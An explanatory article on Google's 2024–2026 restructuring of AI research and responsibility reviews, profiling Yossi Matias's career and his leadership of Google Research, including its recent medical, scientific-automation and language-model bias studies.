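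By February 2026 Google had divided the reviews between two parts of the company. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Products built on those models go through central expert risk reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. Richardson, for Trust and Safety, and Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, introduced the system in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

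The new system covers more stages of development than the old one, and it is clear which body makes the decision for models. It is unclear whether oversight has grown, because the figures for 2023 and 2025 count different things. The 500 reviews of 2023 assessed whether and how a project should go ahead, while the more than 350 exercises Google reported for 2025 tested whether specialists could make its AI systems produce harmful content.

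The arrangement changed again in August 2026. Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility unit of about 90 people into global affairs, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The unit tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building.

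Their second worry is that the move takes the unit further from the models, whereas Pichai said in April 2024 that he was moving Croak's former teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer. It is unknown how many of those researchers are in the unit. Google's description of the Launch Review forum predates the unit's move to global affairs, so it does not settle what part the unit will now have in approving models.

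## Yossi Matias as head of Google Research

Yossi Matias has led Google Research under Manyika since the April 2024 reorganisation, in which Pichai also moved the responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind. By then Matias had been at Google for more than 17 years. For most of that time he ran its development centre in Israel and held a second job elsewhere in the company.

### From Tel Aviv to Google Research

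Matias came to Google from the computer science faculty of Tel Aviv University, and had earlier been a research scientist at Bell Labs. He is best known among computer scientists for streaming algorithms, which process data too large to store. They read each record once and keep only a small summary, which they can use to estimate, for example, how many different items the data contains. He shared the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for this work.

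Matias set up Google's centre in Tel Aviv and later merged it with the one in Haifa, according to an older biography, Stanford University's *Prof. Yossi Matias*. Google's own biographies simplify this by calling him the founder of its centre in Israel. Google already had the Haifa centre when Globes (2006), an Israeli business newspaper, reported on 17 October 2006 that it had hired Matias to head a second one in Tel Aviv. The merger came in 2009, after the head of the Haifa centre, Yoelle Maarek, had left for Yahoo.

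Over the same years, Matias also helped lead Google Search for more than a decade. His Google Research profile credits him with Google Trends, which charts the popularity of search terms, and with Autocomplete, which finishes a query as the user types. Maarek had led the development of Autocomplete, then called Google Suggest, so Matias wasn't solely responsible for it. Google made him a vice-president in December 2014 and kept him in both jobs, according to Tel Aviv University's *TAU professor becomes Google VP* (2014).

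He then moved towards research with a public purpose. By 2023 he was on Google Research's leadership team and was global lead for its AI work on health and the climate crisis, according to his biography for Techsylvania, a technology conference. He also led work on crisis response, including emergency alerts in Search, flood forecasts and wildfire detection, and oversaw Google's research centre in Africa. He therefore already ran a good part of Google Research's applied work when Pichai needed a head for the division.

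### Pichai's note of April 2024

Google had already moved the Brain team out of Google Research in 2023. In his note to staff a year later, Pichai announced that the remaining teams that focused on building models would move to Google DeepMind as well. He said this would make it easier to manage the enormous computing power needed to train large models, and would give product divisions a single place to get models to build on.

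Google Research kept what Pichai called "a clear and distinct mandate" in three areas: computing systems, including quantum computing; foundational machine learning and algorithms; and applied science and society. He credited its researchers with developing the foundations of all Google's products. But its mandate also became narrower. Besides the model builders and the responsible AI teams, Google Research lost its groups for computational photography (improving pictures with software) and for AI that runs on a phone. These groups went to Platforms & Devices, a new division that combined Android and Chrome with Google's own hardware.

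Pichai wrote in his note that Manyika would go on overseeing Google Research "with Yossi as the dedicated leader reporting to him". He did not give Matias's surname or title, a starting date, or a reason for choosing him. "Dedicated" probably means that Matias would lead only Google Research, while Manyika also oversaw Labs and Technology & Society. The note doesn't make clear whether the job was new, but Globes, in its article on the appointment, described Manyika as the current head of Google's research. If that is right, Google Research had gone a year without a full-time head.

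### How the post differs from Dean's

Matias runs Dean's old organisation but is less senior in the company than Dean was. An undated Google event page from before the reorganisations lists Dean as senior vice-president for research and health, and Matias as a vice-president of engineering who also headed the Israeli centre. Matias is still a vice-president, one grade below the post Dean held, and Manyika is between him and Pichai in the reporting line.

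The larger difference is that Dean had the Brain team until the 2023 merger and could develop large AI models, while Matias's researchers largely build on Gemini, which belongs to Google DeepMind. Their medical system AMIE, for instance, combines Gemini models with software for conducting a consultation. Google Research therefore depends on DeepMind for its most important tool, but Matias avoids the cost and commercial pressure of competing with OpenAI.

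The division of labour isn't absolute, as Matias also leads research on making generative AI more accurate and cheaper to run. One result is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several words and a large model checks them together, so that the large model needs fewer steps to write the same text. Such work can improve Gemini without Google Research having to train it.

### The Globes report and other coverage

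Pichai's note and the main press report on Matias both date from 18 April 2024. Globes' *Google Israel R&D head Yossi Matias moving to global role* cited unnamed sources who expected Matias to move to Silicon Valley to run Google Research. The article also quotes Pichai's email of "today", so its present version was finished after the email was sent. Globes still described the move as "expected", so its reporters may have had the story earlier and added the email later.

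Globes quoted from four paragraphs of the email but not the sentence that names Matias, so it relied on anonymous sources for something Pichai had confirmed in writing. According to both Globes and the email, Matias would lead Google Research and report to Manyika.

Pichai treated the appointment as a detail of a reorganisation and did not mention Israel or California, whereas Globes described a prominent Israeli manager leaving for headquarters after eighteen years in charge of research and development in Israel. By Globes's own chronology, however, he had run the whole operation only since 2009. The limited later evidence is consistent with the move to California. Matias gave an interview at the Mountain View headquarters in October 2025, and a career listing on the aggregator Stackforce places him in the United States.

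General news coverage mostly ignored Matias. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup to ensure it remains at forefront* (2024) concentrated on the executives who gained most: Hassabis, who received the model builders, and Rick Osterloh, who received Platforms & Devices. It also relayed Business Insider's suggestion that the change might reduce quarrels between teams over computing resources. But the article wrongly said that the remaining teams in Google's AI research group would merge with DeepMind. Pichai moved only the teams that focused on building models, but a reader could easily have concluded that Google Research no longer existed.

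Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported this correctly and quoted the three areas that Google Research would keep, but it also left out Matias. Pichai used only a first name, which probably made it harder for reporters who didn't know the company well to identify Matias.

One critic, Poulson (2024), focused on Matias. *Google promoting founder of Google Israel R&D to global research chief* presented the appointment alongside Google's dismissal, the day before, of 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Poulson, who worked at Google Research until 2018, offered no evidence of a link beyond the timing. Pichai warned staff in the same note against using the workplace to "debate politics", so he plainly had the protests in mind. But he also wrote that he had discussed the changes to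 the Android and hardware divisions with one of the executives concerned for "many months", so Google had evidently planned at least part of the reorganisation well before the protest.

### Who took over in Israel

It is unclear who succeeded Matias at the Israeli development centre. Globes named no successor, and Pichai did not mention the centre. Stackforce, an aggregator, lists Matias as starting as head of Google Research in May 2024 and leaving the Israeli post in August. If those dates are correct, he held both jobs for about three months, which would have given Google time to find a successor. But the listing is weak evidence, and it conflicts slightly with Pichai's note, which already describes Matias as leader in April.

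Barak Regev, the chief executive of Google Israel, did not take over his post from Matias, though he is easily mistaken for his successor. Yossi Hatoni (2026) reported in *ברק רגב, מנכ"ל גוגל ישראל, מונה לסגן נשיא בחברה* that Regev has held the post since March 2017. He therefore worked alongside Matias for seven years. Google made Regev a vice-president in November 2026.

Globes reported about 2,000 research and development staff in Israel in April 2024, while Matias's Google Research profile lists more than 2,500 people at the centre. The figures may refer to different dates, or the higher one may include people outside research and development.

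### Research under Matias in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Google announced several results within two weeks. *Google Research Head Yossi Matias* (Kantrowitz, 2025) lists two of them. Language models had helped find a possible new way to treat cancer, and Google said its quantum chip had run a calculation 13,000 times faster than classical supercomputers could. Google also made more of Earth AI available, which lets users ask questions about maps, satellite data and similar sources in ordinary language. When Kantrowitz asked what automated research would mean for human researchers, Matias said he expected AI to lead to more of them.

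AMIE had meanwhile moved from simulated consultations to real patients. From April to November 2025, 98 people at one medical centre described their symptoms to it before an urgent appointment with a doctor. Physicians watched every conversation and could step in, but never had to stop one for safety reasons. They noted one hallucination (a statement the system had made up) and added clinical information in five conversations. In surveys, doctors reported reading AMIE's transcript before 44 of the visits and finding it helpful in 33 of those.

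*The Lancet* published the study in 2026. The study is evidence that such a system can work under supervision in a clinic, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the system improves patients' care.

Empirical Research Assistance, which *Nature* published the same year, automates part of a scientist's programming. The user supplies a task with a numerical score, such as forecast accuracy. A language model writes a program, the system scores it, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. In one test the system produced 14 models that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The method suits problems where researchers can agree on a score, and would be less useful where the difficulty is deciding what to measure. In April 2026 Google Research (2026) published a post on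 four ways its own scientists were using it.

A third system, the Planetary Prediction Engine, chooses its own data and models to answer questions about places. Its developers tested it on the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by having it predict which health zones the disease would reach next. Over five weekly forecasts, its ten highest-ranked zones included 15 of the 18 newly affected zones, or 83%, against about 73% for the best public model, a difference of about two zones. The result is encouraging for anyone deciding where to send vaccines or staff, but one outbreak isn't enough to show that the system is reliably better.

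Matias and Manyika are both authors of all three papers. This suggests that Manyika's connection with Google Research goes beyond approving its budget, though author lists do not show how much either man contributed.

### The "magic cycle"

Matias describes the purpose of Google Research as a "magic cycle" that runs from a research breakthrough to real-world impact. In the 2026 Google podcast episode *Yossi Matias on the golden age of research*, he applied the phrase to flood forecasting, the medical model MedGemma, and Gemini for Science, a set of research tools that includes Empirical Research Assistance.

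This fits his career, much of which he spent turning research into features of Search. It also gives Google Research a way to justify itself now that other teams build the company's main AI models. But Pichai's mandate also covers foundational work, some of which may take decades to affect a product, if it ever does. Google has funded quantum computing for years, for example, on the basis of milestones rather than practical uses. It is hard to tell from the slogan how Matias would choose between such a project and one that could help hospitals next year.

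### Responsible AI and his remit in late 2026

Matias still holds the post. His Google Research profile listed him as head on 1 December 2026, and INSEAD, a business school, listed him as general manager of Google Research in late November. He therefore kept the post through the August 2026 reshuffle at Google DeepMind.

His stated remit does not include responsible AI, as one would expect after Pichai moved those teams in 2024. The nearest item was "Socio-technical research", the study of technology and the people and institutions that use it. The phrase appears in a November 2024 biography on the website of TechAviv, a network of Israeli founders, and was still in his biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, in January 2026. By June, Google's author page for Matias listed "Cultural and Behavioral Intelligence" in its place. The December profile contains neither phrase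 and describes his work on societal impact as covering health, education and "planetary intelligence".

The change is weak evidence that Google Research has dropped a field of study, because biographies get shortened and reworded for many reasons. Its recent papers suggest that it has not. For *Location Not Found* (2026), Matias and his co-authors asked 32 language models questions in 12 languages about topics such as laws and measurements, without naming a country. The models tended to give answers that were correct for the United States, even when the question was in another language. The bias was worse in models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

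In another 2026 paper, Matias and colleagues argued that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by learning to recognise what they don't know. They proposed training models to express doubt in proportion to their actual uncertainty. Google would once have counted the problems in both papers as responsible AI, and Google Research evidently still works on them under other names.
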